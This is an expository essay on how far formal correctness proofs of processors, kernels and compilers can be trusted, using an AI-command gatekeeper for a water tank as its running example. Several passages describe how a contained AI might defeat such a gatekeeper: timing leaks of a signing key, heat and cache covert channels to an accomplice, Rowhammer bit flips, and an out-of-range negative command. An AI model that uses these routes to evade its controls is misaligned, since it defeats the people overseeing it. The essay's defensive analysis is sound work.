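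People who rely on the light switch still have to trust the specification of allowed exchanges, Coq's proof kernel, the network chip, the switch itself, and the translation of the processor's description into a circuit. The processor comes from Kami, a framework for proving hardware correct in Coq, and Lööw and colleagues noted in 2019 that hardware proofs of this kind relied on unproved translation into languages such as Verilog. Kami's definition of hardware also leaves out exact timing, so the theorem cannot guarantee that a deadline is met or rule out timing leaks.

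### Keeping secrets at the level of the circuit

Timing leaks matter if the gatekeeper holds a signing key. A processor that takes longer with some keys than with others may reveal the key to an AI that measures the delay. Two earlier projects, Knox and Parfait, addressed this for hardware security modules, devices that hold a key and use it on request. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) credits Knox with a property called information-preserving refinement, which means that a device's wires reveal nothing to an attacker beyond what its specified answers would. Parfait proved this property for a specific program on a minimal processor, treating the program and circuit together. Lau and colleagues object that this gives engineers no general way to build and prove the two parts separately.

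Their own method, Granite, restores the boundary with a leakage contract, which is an ISA plus a statement of what each instruction may reveal through its timing. In the contract they used, an addition reveals nothing, and a load from memory reveals the address but not the value. A multiplication reveals whether either number is zero, because multiplying by zero may take less time.

Write L(p, s, n) for everything the contract lets a program reveal in n instructions, where p is the public data and s the secret. Write W(p, s, m) for what an attacker sees on the processor's external wires over m clock cycles. The processor keeps the contract if, for every p:

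(L(p, s₁, n) = L(p, s₂, n) for all s₁, s₂ and n) → (W(p, s₁, m) = W(p, s₂, m) for all s₁, s₂ and m)

The programmer must establish the left side, and the processor proof then supplies the right side. For the processor proof, Lau and colleagues imagine a shadow copy of the processor that contains dummy values instead of secrets. Whenever a secret would affect the timing, the copy receives only the information the contract allows to leak, such as whether a branch was taken. If the copy still matches the real processor's timing cycle for cycle, the timing can't depend on anything else about the secret.

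The processor has a four-stage pipeline, so it works on several instructions at once. It handles interrupts, exchanges data with external devices, and guesses which way branches will go. Such guessing made the Spectre attacks possible. The theorem rules out such attacks on this processor, although its statement doesn't mention them. The design is still a research prototype with one core and a subset of RISC-V instructions.

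The proof also exposed an omission in the contract. A program can set the address to which the processor jumps when an interrupt arrives, and this address affects what the processor does next. The original contract did not list the address as revealed, and the proof failed until Lau and colleagues added it. Earlier work that looked only at the ISA had missed the problem.

They then joined the processor proof to a proved analysis of machine code and applied it to Salsa20, an encryption program. The resulting theorem mentions neither the compiler nor the 700-line contract, so both leave the trusted computing base. What remains is:

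- the definition of what an attacker can do and see at the processor's wires;
- the models of the memory and of the outside world;
- the proof kernel of Rocq, as Coq is now called;
- a 200-line program that prints the design as Verilog.

The joined theorem is about secrecy. It does not show that Salsa20 encrypts correctly, but the processor proof covers correct execution, so someone could join it to a proof of Salsa20's correctness. The theorem assumes an attacker who can observe signals at every clock cycle, but who cannot observe power use or radio emissions and has no physical access. An AI at the other end of a data cable roughly fits this description if the cable is its only connection.

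### When the documentation is wrong

Proofs now cover processors beyond the research prototypes. *Comprehensive Formal Verification* (2025) covers CHERIoT-Ibex, a variant of the small open-source RISC-V core Ibex in which every memory pointer carries limits on where it may point and what it may do. *Formal verification of CHERI-CVA6* (Ploix, 2026) presents work on another core with this protection. For the ordinary Ibex, Ploix proved that the design and its specification produce the same memory operations in the same order, however long they run. Ploix proved the separate properties with a model checker, which automatically examines a design's possible states, and then used the proof assistant Lean to check that together they imply the full result.

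Ibex is also the main processor in OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip. The blocks around a core matter as much as the core, because drivers reach the gauge and the pump through them. In *Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026), an AI model compared simulations of four OpenTitan blocks with their documentation. It made nine reports on the unmodified designs, which amounted to four real contradictions, one in each block. Tests on altered designs revealed a fifth.

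One of these concerns the pattern generator. According to the documentation, disabling a channel returns the channel's outputs to their inactive levels, but in the RTL, a channel disabled before its pattern is complete stays active. If the pump were wired to such an output, a driver proved correct against the documentation could send "disable" and leave the pump running, which could flood the tank.

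Ordinary tests may not reveal this kind of error. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues inserted 564 bugs into the four blocks and confirmed that at least 41 violated the documentation but passed every functional test they ran. One remedy is to take the specification from the devices' Verilog instead of the documentation. A talk at the seL4 Summit (2026) described extracting proved specifications this way for use in driver proofs. The device specification then becomes a shared middle layer, as Next does for the processor.

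### Below the RTL

A synthesis tool converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. Layout software then places the gates and routes the wires, and a factory makes the chip. Silver's developers trusted the synthesis tool. Commercial equivalence checkers can compare its output with the RTL, but Lööw and colleagues point out that these checkers don't produce proofs that would fit into their theorem. Researchers have since built a synthesis tool that carries proofs down to the netlist for a restricted part of Verilog. The FM9001 proof avoided the problem in 1991 because it was about the netlist itself.

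Layout introduces physical quantities that the netlist leaves out. Gates take time to switch and signals take time to travel, so the clock must be slow enough for the slowest path. Engineers calculate this limit from measured delays and leave a margin for variation.

A proof about the design can't rule out manufacturing defects in an individual chip, such as a wire stuck permanently at 0, so engineers test every chip for them. Brock wrote a simulator for stuck wires and often used it before proving a circuit correct, to make sure that tests could detect these faults.

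A good chip can also become faulty. Someone may tamper with it at the factory or on the way to the customer. Its transistors slow with age, so a signal may start to arrive too late for the clock. A particle of radiation can flip a stored bit. Error-correcting memory can repair many such flips, and two processors running the same program can stop the pump if their results differ. Such measures make failure less likely, and engineers estimate by how much from measured fault rates.

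A claim that a processor is "verified" therefore needs to state which level the proof reaches. The makers and critics of VIPER, a British processor, disputed this point in the 1980s. Each row of the table gives a leading proof for one layer. The proofs concern different systems, so they cannot simply be combined into one theorem.

| Layer | Leading proof | Proved against | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
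| Policy | The tank theorem and larger ones of its kind | World model and safety specification | The real equipment fits the model |
| Checking program and drivers | Light switch (Erbsen and colleagues) | Allowed exchanges with devices | The specification is the right one; the devices follow their protocols |
| Operating system | seL4 on 64-bit RISC-V, one core | Abstract specification and security properties | Boot code, assembly code, cache handling, DMA devices |
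| Compiler | CakeML on Silver (Lööw and colleagues) | Definition of the source language, then the ISA | The program is loaded correctly |
| ISA | Drops out when both proofs use the same model | Software proof above, processor proof below | For most commercial chips, that the model is accurate |
| RTL | Granite's processor (Lau and colleagues) | ISA with leakage contract | Memory model, translation to Verilog |
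| Netlist | FM9001 (Brock and colleagues) | Its instruction set | Gate models, the chip maker's software |
| Layout | No theorem joined to the layers above | Equivalence and timing checks | Measured delays, the checking tools |
| Physical chip | None | Tests of each chip | No undetected defects, tampering, ageing or bit flips |
| Gauge and pump | None | Calibration and inspection | A2 and A3 in the tank theorem |

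### Down to the quarks?

A critic of gatekeepers argued on the forum LessWrong that proofs like these could never be enough. An attacker might flip bits in the gatekeeper's memory, so its hardware would need a proof down to the level of quarks. The AI might also send signals by varying the temperature of its own processor, which would affect the air conditioning. The critic said the proof would have to cover the AI, the gatekeeper, the power generator and the air conditioner together, at the level of the Schrödinger equation, and that even this proof might fail if the AI discovered new physics.

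A proof needs only a sound abstraction, a simpler description that allows everything the real system can do, so most of the above is more than it requires. Let α(x) be the bits that correspond to a physical state x of the chip. The abstraction is sound if, whenever the chip goes from x to x′ in one clock cycle, the circuit model allows the step from α(x) to α(x′). This is the forward simulation used for seL4, with physics in place of the C code. An enormous number of physical states correspond to the same bits, and the proof doesn't have to distinguish between them.

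Digital circuits are designed to make this possible. Suppose each gate reads any voltage below 0.3 V as 0 and any voltage above 0.7 V as 1, and always outputs less than 0.1 V for a 0 or more than 0.9 V for a 1. The next gate then reads the correct bit despite noise of up to 0.2 V between them, regardless of how individual electrons move.

The proof doesn't need a model of the air conditioner either. If the gates work at every temperature from 0 to 70 °C, the proof covers anything the air conditioner might do within that range. A separate cut-out can stop the pump if the temperature leaves the range, and another can stop it if the supply voltage leaves its own range. A simulation of the quarks would be weaker, because it would follow a particular starting state that nobody could measure. It would also rest on a model, the Schrödinger equation, which describes known physics, so new physics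 could break that proof too.

The objection is right that the last step, from silicon to bits, depends on measurement. Engineers measure chips under the conditions they expect, but an AI could search for conditions they did not think to try. In the standard example, Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells very rapidly and can flip bits in neighbouring cells. The usual models of memory don't allow for this. Giving the gatekeeper its own board, memory and power supply removes many of the AI's opportunities to cause such faults, but it does not prove that none remain.

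The point about heat is also still valid, but its importance depends on the specification. Heat from a processor can carry information out through the air conditioning, but it can't put water in the tank, so the tank theorem still holds unless something at the other end responds by opening a valve. A specification that forbade the AI to pass information to an accomplice would be much harder to enforce, because leaking a few bits could be enough to violate it. Engineers would have to block or limit every physical path out of the AI's machine, and they couldn't use a theorem about the gatekeeper to check whether they had found every path.

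## What does a correctness proof assume without saying so?

Some assumptions are stated explicitly, such as A1 to A4 for the tank or the seven conditions on seL4's published list. Others are built into the formal model's definitions, and nobody writes them down because nobody notices them. Computer scientists and philosophers argued between 1979 and 1989 about how much these unstated assumptions matter. During those years, a British government laboratory designed a microprocessor that its sellers advertised as proved correct, and the argument over the word "proved" ended in a lawsuit.

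### The debate of 1979 to 1989

Proofs about programs are almost as old as programs. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates Alan Turing's to 1948. By the 1970s many computer scientists hoped such proofs would make software as trustworthy as mathematics. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that mathematicians get their confidence from each other rather than from formal logic. They explain a proof to colleagues, who rephrase it, generalise it and use it, and sometimes find the mistake. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo and colleagues thought proofs about programs would never get this treatment because they were too long and dull for anyone to read.

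That part of the argument has not held up well. They predicted that a programmer who fed a real program to an automatic verifier would never see the message "VERIFIED", but a machine checks seL4's proofs, and nobody has to read them. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a book of computer science classics, a colleague objected to its "polemical overreach".

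Their other objections hold however well a machine checks the proof. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step. The tank's owner wants a dry floor, someone translated that into "the level never exceeds 10 m", and no theorem proves that the translation is right. De Millo and colleagues also feared what they called the Titanic effect, in which people who believe that a structure is provably right remove its redundancies, so that any failure is a bad one. They already saw signs of this in Euclid, a programming language for verified software, whose designers had made no special provision for handling runtime errors because they expected verified programs not to have any.

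The philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical claim in *Program verification* (1988), that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and people can learn what physical processes do only from experience.

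Ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal. They complained that he had attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had done so, quoting Hoare's statement that people can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text, by pure deduction. Barwise quoted the same passage in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 review of the quarrel, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that the quotation omitted four words, "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words did not settle much, because "environment" could mean either the computer's real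 surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

Barwise's position is roughly the one most people in the field hold today. A proof is about a model, and Barwise called forgetting this the Fallacy of Identification. Whether the real thing fits the model is an empirical question, as in any application of mathematics to the world. William Bevier and William Young, who had proved parts of the 1989 stack, and their colleague M. K. Smith argued that for computers the fit is very good, because a physical AND gate behaves almost exactly like the logical function. Barwise agreed, but wrote that modelling the computer is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling its surroundings and its users, which a complete system also requires.

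So Fetzer was right about the logic but too pessimistic about its consequences. A1 to A4 imply that the tank's level stays at or below 10 m, and no experiment could refute that implication. "This tank will not overflow" is a prediction about the physical tank, and an overflow would refute it. The proof is a good reason to believe the prediction, but only to the extent that there are separate, empirical reasons to believe A1 to A4.

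### VIPER

The microprocessor was VIPER, the "verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability". Three engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence, designed it for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. They deliberately kept it simple, with few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and it stops when it detects an error in itself. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) describes it as the first commercially available microprocessor whose design anyone claimed to have proved correct. One sales document advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

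The laboratory contracted the proofs to the University of Cambridge, where Avra Cohn carried them out. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, published in 1989, explained what they covered. The designers had described VIPER at four levels:

| Description | What it contains | State of the proof in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | The effect of each instruction on memory and the visible registers | The standard for the levels below |
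| Major state | Each instruction as a sequence of events | Cohn proved that it matches the top level |
| Block model | The decoder, arithmetic unit, memory and other blocks, and the connections between them | Cohn derived what each instruction does, but did not finish the comparison with the top level |
| Gates | The circuit itself | No formal proof; one of the designers had checked it with a simulation method |

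The one finished proof established less than it seems to. Both descriptions used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not check whether that expression was correct. If it had specified subtraction where addition was required, the proof would still have succeeded. Cohn wrote that nobody could usefully call VIPER "verified" on that basis alone.

The top level also left out that an operator can reset a real VIPER from outside and that the chip times out if the memory fails to respond. Cohn therefore had to assume that neither happened while an instruction was running. A chip that handled both wrongly could still have satisfied the specification.

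Cohn found only minor errors in the top-level specification and the major-state model. None of them appeared in the chips, but the manufacturers had been building the chips before the proof work was done, apparently from different design documents. It was therefore unclear how much a proof about the formal description could add to the chips' safety. The designers had supplied the block model partly as a diagram, and translating it into logic took some guesswork. In the first translation, Cohn swapped the names of two lines, derived plausible results from the faulty version, and found the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

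Another piece of sales literature said the gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to the specification. Cohn thought this claim could be called false. Brock and Hunt (1991), who designed the FM9001, examined it too and concluded that the evidence did not support it.

Charter Technologies, a company that had sold development tools for VIPER, sued the ministry. In May 1991 a defence minister, Kenneth Carlisle, told Parliament that there was "debate among theoreticians" about the proof but that nobody had found an error in the design. He called VIPER the best processor then available for safety-critical work, though the ministry was not using it in any safety-critical system. Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, shows that he then declined to say more, citing the legal proceedings. Hansard's *Charter Technologies Liquidation* records that the company was in liquidation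 by June, and no court ever ruled on what "proved" had meant.

The minister and Cohn did not really contradict each other. VIPER may well have been an excellent chip, but buyers could not tell from the word "proved" which descriptions the proof had compared, or under what conditions.

### Five kinds of assumption

Buyers would have been better off with a list of the proof's assumptions. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on the "fine print" of security proofs, sorts such assumptions into three kinds.

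Environmental assumptions are conditions that whoever installs the system can enforce. The first proof of seL4's confidentiality required the kernel's device interrupt delivery to be disabled, because the kernel did not isolate interrupts between partitions. Drivers had to poll their devices instead.

A correctness proof makes assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. In 2013 Khakpour, Schwarz and Dam proved that a program on an ARM processor cannot learn another program's data by running ordinary instructions. Their attacker can observe registers, memory and a few other pieces of processor state, but has no clock. Murray and van Oorschot see a moral hazard in such choices, because assuming a weaker attacker always makes the theorem easier to prove.

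Domain hypotheses are assumptions about things in the world that the people installing the system don't control. For example, most proofs assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it, but Rowhammer shows that this is false for many real memory chips.

A correctness proof also assumes that the specification says what people meant and that the tools that check the proof are sound. Cohn's block-model proofs took several million elementary steps, so trusting them meant trusting the theorem prover, the operating system under it and the machine it ran on. A colleague suggested writing proofs in a standard format that a second, independent program could check, and the seL4 Foundation says its proof assistant now supports this.

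| Kind | In the tank | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The level is at or below the rim at the start (A1) | The operator looks before switching on |
| Attacker | The AI can affect the pump only by sending commands | Someone searches for other routes |
| Domain | The gauge reads true and the pump obeys (A2, A3) | Calibration and maintenance |
| Specification | "Never above 10 m" is enough to keep the floor dry | The owner reads it, and someone tries to think of a flood it permits |
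| Tools | The proof kernel accepts only valid proofs | A second checker |

An assumption can change from one kind to another, and engineers can sometimes cause the change. Assumption A4 is that water enters only through the pump. If the tank is open to the sky, this is a hypothesis about the weather, but fitting a lid makes it a condition that an inspector can enforce.

The attacker's row is implicit in A3 rather than listed separately among A1 to A4. Under A3, the pump adds nothing when the gatekeeper blocks a command, which rules out a second wire.

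### Assumptions nobody listed

The tank's theorem has another gap of this sort. The model describes a command u as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI sends −5 when the level is 9.9 m. The gatekeeper computes 9.9 + 0.2 × (−5) = 8.9 and passes the command. By A3, the pump then adds at most −1 m of water, so it must remove at least a metre, which it can't do. If the pump's driver ignores the minus sign and caps the power at maximum, the level rises to 10.1 m. The theorem is still true, because A3 is false for that command. But a person checking A3 would probably never try a negative number, because the model had already excluded them. Once somebody notices the gap, one extra line in the gatekeeper can fix it by rejecting any command outside the range.

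Murray and van Oorschot found a larger example inside the ARM proof by Khakpour and colleagues. The proof uses a formal model of the instruction set that Fox and Myreen had tested extensively against real processors. But some corner cases have no fixed behaviour to test against, because ARM deliberately leaves them open in its manual so that chip makers can choose. The manual labels some results UNKNOWN and some behaviour UNPREDICTABLE. An UNKNOWN value, according to the manual, can vary "from moment to moment".

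The model treats UNPREDICTABLE behaviour roughly as an error, after which it specifies nothing. It represents every UNKNOWN value by the same constant, ARB, whose value is unspecified. One could therefore prove in this model that an instruction with an UNKNOWN result gives the same answer every time, which could easily be false on a real chip. To discover the problem, a reader would have to examine how roughly 7,000 lines of definitions treat these cases. A safer model would allow any value, chosen afresh each time.

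This matters most for confidentiality proofs, which compare two runs, because a constant ARB automatically gives both runs the same UNKNOWN results. On a real chip, an UNKNOWN value might be something another program left behind. A sentence in the manual rules this out by forbidding UNKNOWN values from returning information that the program could not otherwise get. Murray and van Oorschot conclude that the isolation theorem is probably fine, and they seem to be right, but the conclusion depends on every chip maker having followed that rule. The gatekeeper's own code could avoid instructions that produce UNKNOWN values, but the AI's program could not be relied on to do so.

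In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, a team completed a proof that the seL4 kernel stops information from flowing between isolated partitions. The team also described a possible hole in the proof. If someone moved the kernel to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never read, and forgot to clear them when switching between programs, one program could leave messages there for the next, and the theorem could still hold.

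Within a month Anna Lyons found such a channel on ARMv6, the platform for which the team had verified the kernel. The ARM instructions LDREX and STREX help programs share memory safely. LDREX reads a location, and the processor records the read in its exclusive monitor. A later STREX writes to the location only if that record is still there, and it reports whether the write succeeded. seL4 did not clear the exclusive monitor when it switched programs. In principle, one program could send a bit by choosing whether to execute LDREX, and the next could read that bit by trying STREX.

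The proof missed this channel because the team left the exclusive monitor out of their hardware model, since the kernel never used it. The theorem was true of the model, but the two programs could still communicate on the real hardware. An AI could not have used the channel to change the tank gatekeeper's stored limit, but it might have used it to signal an accomplice in another compartment.

The team responded by using proof to search for other state the kernel needed to clear. They tried to prove a confidentiality property about Fox and Myreen's more detailed model of the instruction set, reasoning that any such state would obstruct the proof. A person reading the model might have found the same state, but the proof gave the team more confidence that they had missed nothing in it. The proof could not reveal state that Fox and Myreen had left out of the model.

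### Changes for the proof and changes against attacks

Proving a system correct usually changes it. Programmers rewrite code to make it possible to reason about, and the people who install the system accept restrictions so that the proof's assumptions hold. Murray and van Oorschot ask how many of these changes improve security. They write P for the set of changes and restrictions that a proof needs, and A for the set that would stop real attacks in a particular setting. They suspect most researchers think the two sets are nearly the same.

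Some changes clearly both make a proof possible and remove a real hazard. For example, the new thresholds that made the HyPLC water-treatment code provable also removed a way for a real tank to overflow.

Others are in P but perhaps not in A. seL4's ban on interrupts makes sense for an owner who fears that programs will use them to signal to each other. An owner whose components all come from trusted authors may only want to keep their memory separate. For that owner the ban is a burden with no benefit, but the theorem doesn't cover a system with interrupts on. A weaker theorem that would fit probably exists, but in 2018 nobody had proved it. Dowling and Paterson added an extra message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that they could analyse two of its phases separately by standard methods. Their proof doesn't show whether the message stops an attack or only makes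 the analysis easier. The theorem doesn't cover the original protocol, so users who want the theorem to apply must add the message, which makes each connection slower to start.

A correctness proof does not reflect changes to anything its model leaves out. If the model gives the attacker no clock, for example, closing a timing channel does not strengthen the proof. In the worst case, a change needed to complete the proof creates a weakness that the model cannot represent. seL4's developers added a scheduler that gives partitions fixed turns, which let them prove that no information passes through stored data. They noted that this scheduler might open certain timing channels.

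Murray and van Oorschot offer all this as a set of thought experiments. They do not estimate the size of the overlap for any system, and they say that the more pessimistic possibilities may be rare or may never occur. The question is still useful for a gatekeeper. For example, the tank's owner, impressed by the theorem, might remove an old float switch that cuts the power at 9.95 m, because the switch complicates the model. Removing it would shorten the proof but make the floor less safe, which is a small-scale example of the Titanic effect.

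### When the list can be trusted

The best defence of proofs accepts nearly all of this. Gerwin Klein, who led the 2009 work on seL4, wrote that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and leaves attackers and reviewers with whatever remains. Cormac Herley and van Oorschot wrote that a formal guarantee "concentrates" doubt on the assumptions. An auditor can therefore spend all the available time checking assumptions about boot code, caches and devices.

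Other methods also make assumptions, usually worse ones. A team that tests a program with millions of random inputs assumes the program will never reach an untested state in use. This is almost certainly false for any program of reasonable size, and the team has no short list of places to look for the states it missed.

The defence works only if the list is complete, or nearly so. The seL4 Foundation describes its own as "exhaustive". A proof assistant can ensure completeness in one narrow sense because, as Cohn pointed out, any condition that the prover had to add along the way appears in the final theorem, after the word "if". VIPER's formal statement included the ban on resets, but the sales literature left it out. Formal statements are hard to read, however. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to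 teach two classes on it.

No tool gives the same assurance about definitions. The model did not contain the exclusive monitor, and a proof assistant can't report an assumption about something it has no symbol for. Whether a model contains everything relevant is an empirical question, and some reasons for believing that it does are better than others.

One good reason to trust a model is that many people have used it for different purposes. Arm's *How can you trust formally verified software?* (2017), a talk by Alastair Reid, argues that specifications need testing and several independent uses. When software provers, chip designers and test engineers all rely on the same model, there are more chances to find its errors than when a single team writes one for a single theorem. This resembles the social process that De Millo and colleagues described, applied to the definitions instead of the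 proof.

Another unstated assumption is that somebody has proved the layer below. Lau and colleagues left the interrupt address out of their leakage contract, and the proof about the processor failed until they added it. seL4's developers could not have found a similar omission this way in 2012, because their hardware model was the lowest layer in their proof. Proving the processor moves the unlisted assumptions down a level, to the circuit and then to the physics.

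The property being proved matters at least as much. A tank can overflow only if water gets in, and a plumber can count the pipes, so a list of the ways it can happen may be complete. A secret can leave through any part of the machine that one program can affect and another can observe, including parts nobody has yet thought of as storing anything, so lists of assumptions for secrecy theorems should probably be treated as unfinished. Before the Spectre attacks became public in January 2018, for example, a careful modeller could have left out what a processor does to its cache while executing instructions it only predicts it will need.

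Murray and van Oorschot think it naive to expect every assumption on a long list to hold in a real installation. They expect a proof to keep some of its value when an assumption fails, but they know of no way to measure how much. For example, seL4's assumption about side channels is false, but this does not affect the theorem that protects the gatekeeper's stored limit, because that theorem does not use the assumption.

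## What has gone wrong in systems that had been proved correct?

Since 2011, several research teams have looked for faults in verified software and hardware and found dozens. Most were in parts that nobody had proved correct or in places where the real machine differed from its model, and only a few were in the proved parts.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages and must keep their copies of data consistent, even when a computer crashes or a message is lost. The rules they follow, called a protocol, are hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications and built a tool that duplicated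 and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and returned false errors. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the mostly unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three were in the verification tools.

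Of the eleven shim-layer bugs, nine made a server crash or hang. Many came from plausible but wrong assumptions about the operating system. Verdi's server was written as if one read from the network would always return a client's whole request, and it crashed when a read returned only part. When the server restarted, it treated any failure to open its saved data as if no saved data existed. A temporary shortage of memory could therefore make it answer clients as if their earlier operations had never happened. The driver for the tank's gauge could contain the same mistake. If it reported a failed reading as 0 m, the gatekeeper would approve full power even with the tank already full.

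One of the eleven is harder to classify. Verdi's lead server crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. A function generated from proved code ran out of stack, the memory a program uses to keep track of unfinished function calls. The function computed the right answer in the model, but the proof did not cover how much memory it needed.

The specification bugs did not harm the programs as written. IronFleet's code discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the feature, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider discarding duplicates part of the property they had claimed. In Chapar, an example program contained a check that repeated the condition the program had just tested, so the check could never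 fail.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four unproved systems, including the widely used ZooKeeper and Cassandra. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, an article by the testing company Antithesis, describes bugs in ordinary programs that implement Raft, the protocol Verdi uses, even though Raft has a formal specification. Verdi's developers had proved their code as well as the design.

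This is good evidence that the proofs worked, but it doesn't measure how well. Fonseca and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the bug counts, because the unproved systems are much larger and have far more users. In the mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that a fair comparison would use systems checked by other methods with the same resources.

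The interfaces where the bugs occurred typically had only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for these interfaces and for the verification tools that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A gatekeeper's developers could realistically test their own interfaces this thoroughly.

### CompCert and ten other compilers

Compilers allow a more even comparison, because researchers can give the same programs to proved and unproved ones. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. This works only if each program has a single correct output, so Csmith has to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52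 kinds of unspecified behaviour in the C standard.

Over three years, testers reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Each commercial compiler did both within a few hours of testing.

CompCert was one of the 11. Six of its errors were in the unverified front end, which processes the source code before the proved stages begin. In one case, a program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false. The tank's gatekeeper depends on a single comparison, so an error of this kind could flood the floor. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

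Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore generated invalid instructions. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected them, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's middle end, the proved stages that optimise the program, but they found middle-end errors in every other compiler they tested. They had designed Csmith mainly to find such errors and spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong translations with Csmith.

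The test had gaps, including floating-point arithmetic, which Csmith did not generate and which the tank's gatekeeper might use to compute 9.9 + 0.2u. Unproved compilers were also improving, partly because of the team's bug reports. In a trial with a million programs, the rate of wrong translations by LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, fell from 0.03% in one version to 0.0002% in the next. Intensive testing can evidently make an unproved compiler very reliable, at least on the kinds of program that the testers try.

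### Sancus and VRASED

VRASED and Sancus both add security hardware to the MSP430, a small, low-power processor, and both had published security proofs. In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) found attacks on both designs that violated the proved properties. Van Bulck and Piessens had helped write the Sancus proof.

VRASED lets a trusted computer check remotely whether someone has altered a device's software. The device combines its memory contents with a secret key to compute a short code, which the trusted computer compares with the expected one. In *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018) proved that only the checking routine can use the key, and that the routine leaks nothing about the key except the correct result. The proof covers an attacker who controls all the other software on the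 device but cannot physically tamper with the device. They listed seven assumptions, five about the processor and two about the compiler. Their work exposed a flaw in an earlier design, whose developers had assumed that the processor turns off interrupts instantly.

Sancus protects programs called enclaves, whose code and data the rest of the software can't read. Interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop its current program to deal with something else, created a leak. The processor finishes its current instruction before responding, so the delay reveals how long that instruction took. *Beyond the Surface* (Van Bulck, 2024) recounts an attack that recovered keystrokes from such delays. The designers added padding to make the delay constant, and then proved that interrupts no longer gave an attacker any advantage. Their theorem is that an attacker with interrupts can tell two enclaves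 apart exactly when an attacker without interrupts can.

Bognar and colleagues trace the failures in the two systems to three causes.

The first is a mismatch between the implementation and the model. They found seven in Sancus, which Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, later set out together with two more of their own:

| In the Sancus model | In the actual design | Found |
|---|---|---|
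| No instruction takes more than six clock cycles | One takes seven | 2022 |
| Instructions take their usual time after an interrupt | The first takes one cycle more | 2022 |
| An interrupted enclave can resume only once | It can resume repeatedly | 2022 |
| The code that handles an interrupt cannot restart the enclave | It can | 2022 |
| There is only one enclave | There can be several | 2022 |
| An enclave cannot access unprotected memory | It can | 2022 |
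| An enclave cannot change how interrupts work | It can | 2022 |
| A forbidden memory access raises an exception, which software can handle | It resets the processor | 2024 |
| An enclave cannot reset the processor | It can | 2024 |

The padding hides differences only up to six cycles, so the seven-cycle instruction defeats it. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also say that instructions on this processor family take one to six cycles, so the Sancus team was not alone in believing that six was the maximum.

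A system proved correct can also fail when an attacker has abilities that the model leaves out. The DMA-based side channel that Bognar and colleagues found is presumably an example. *Wait a Cycle*, a 2025 paper by Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck on small devices of this type, objects that security analyses commonly dismiss timing leaks, even though some of these devices use formally verified cryptography.

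The remaining cause is deductive error, where the conclusion does not follow from the model. These errors were probably in VRASED, because nobody had yet reported one in Sancus. Bognar and colleagues warn that the same attacks may work on at least three later designs that reuse VRASED's security arguments. They published patches for the flaws they found, but note that patches do not address the causes.

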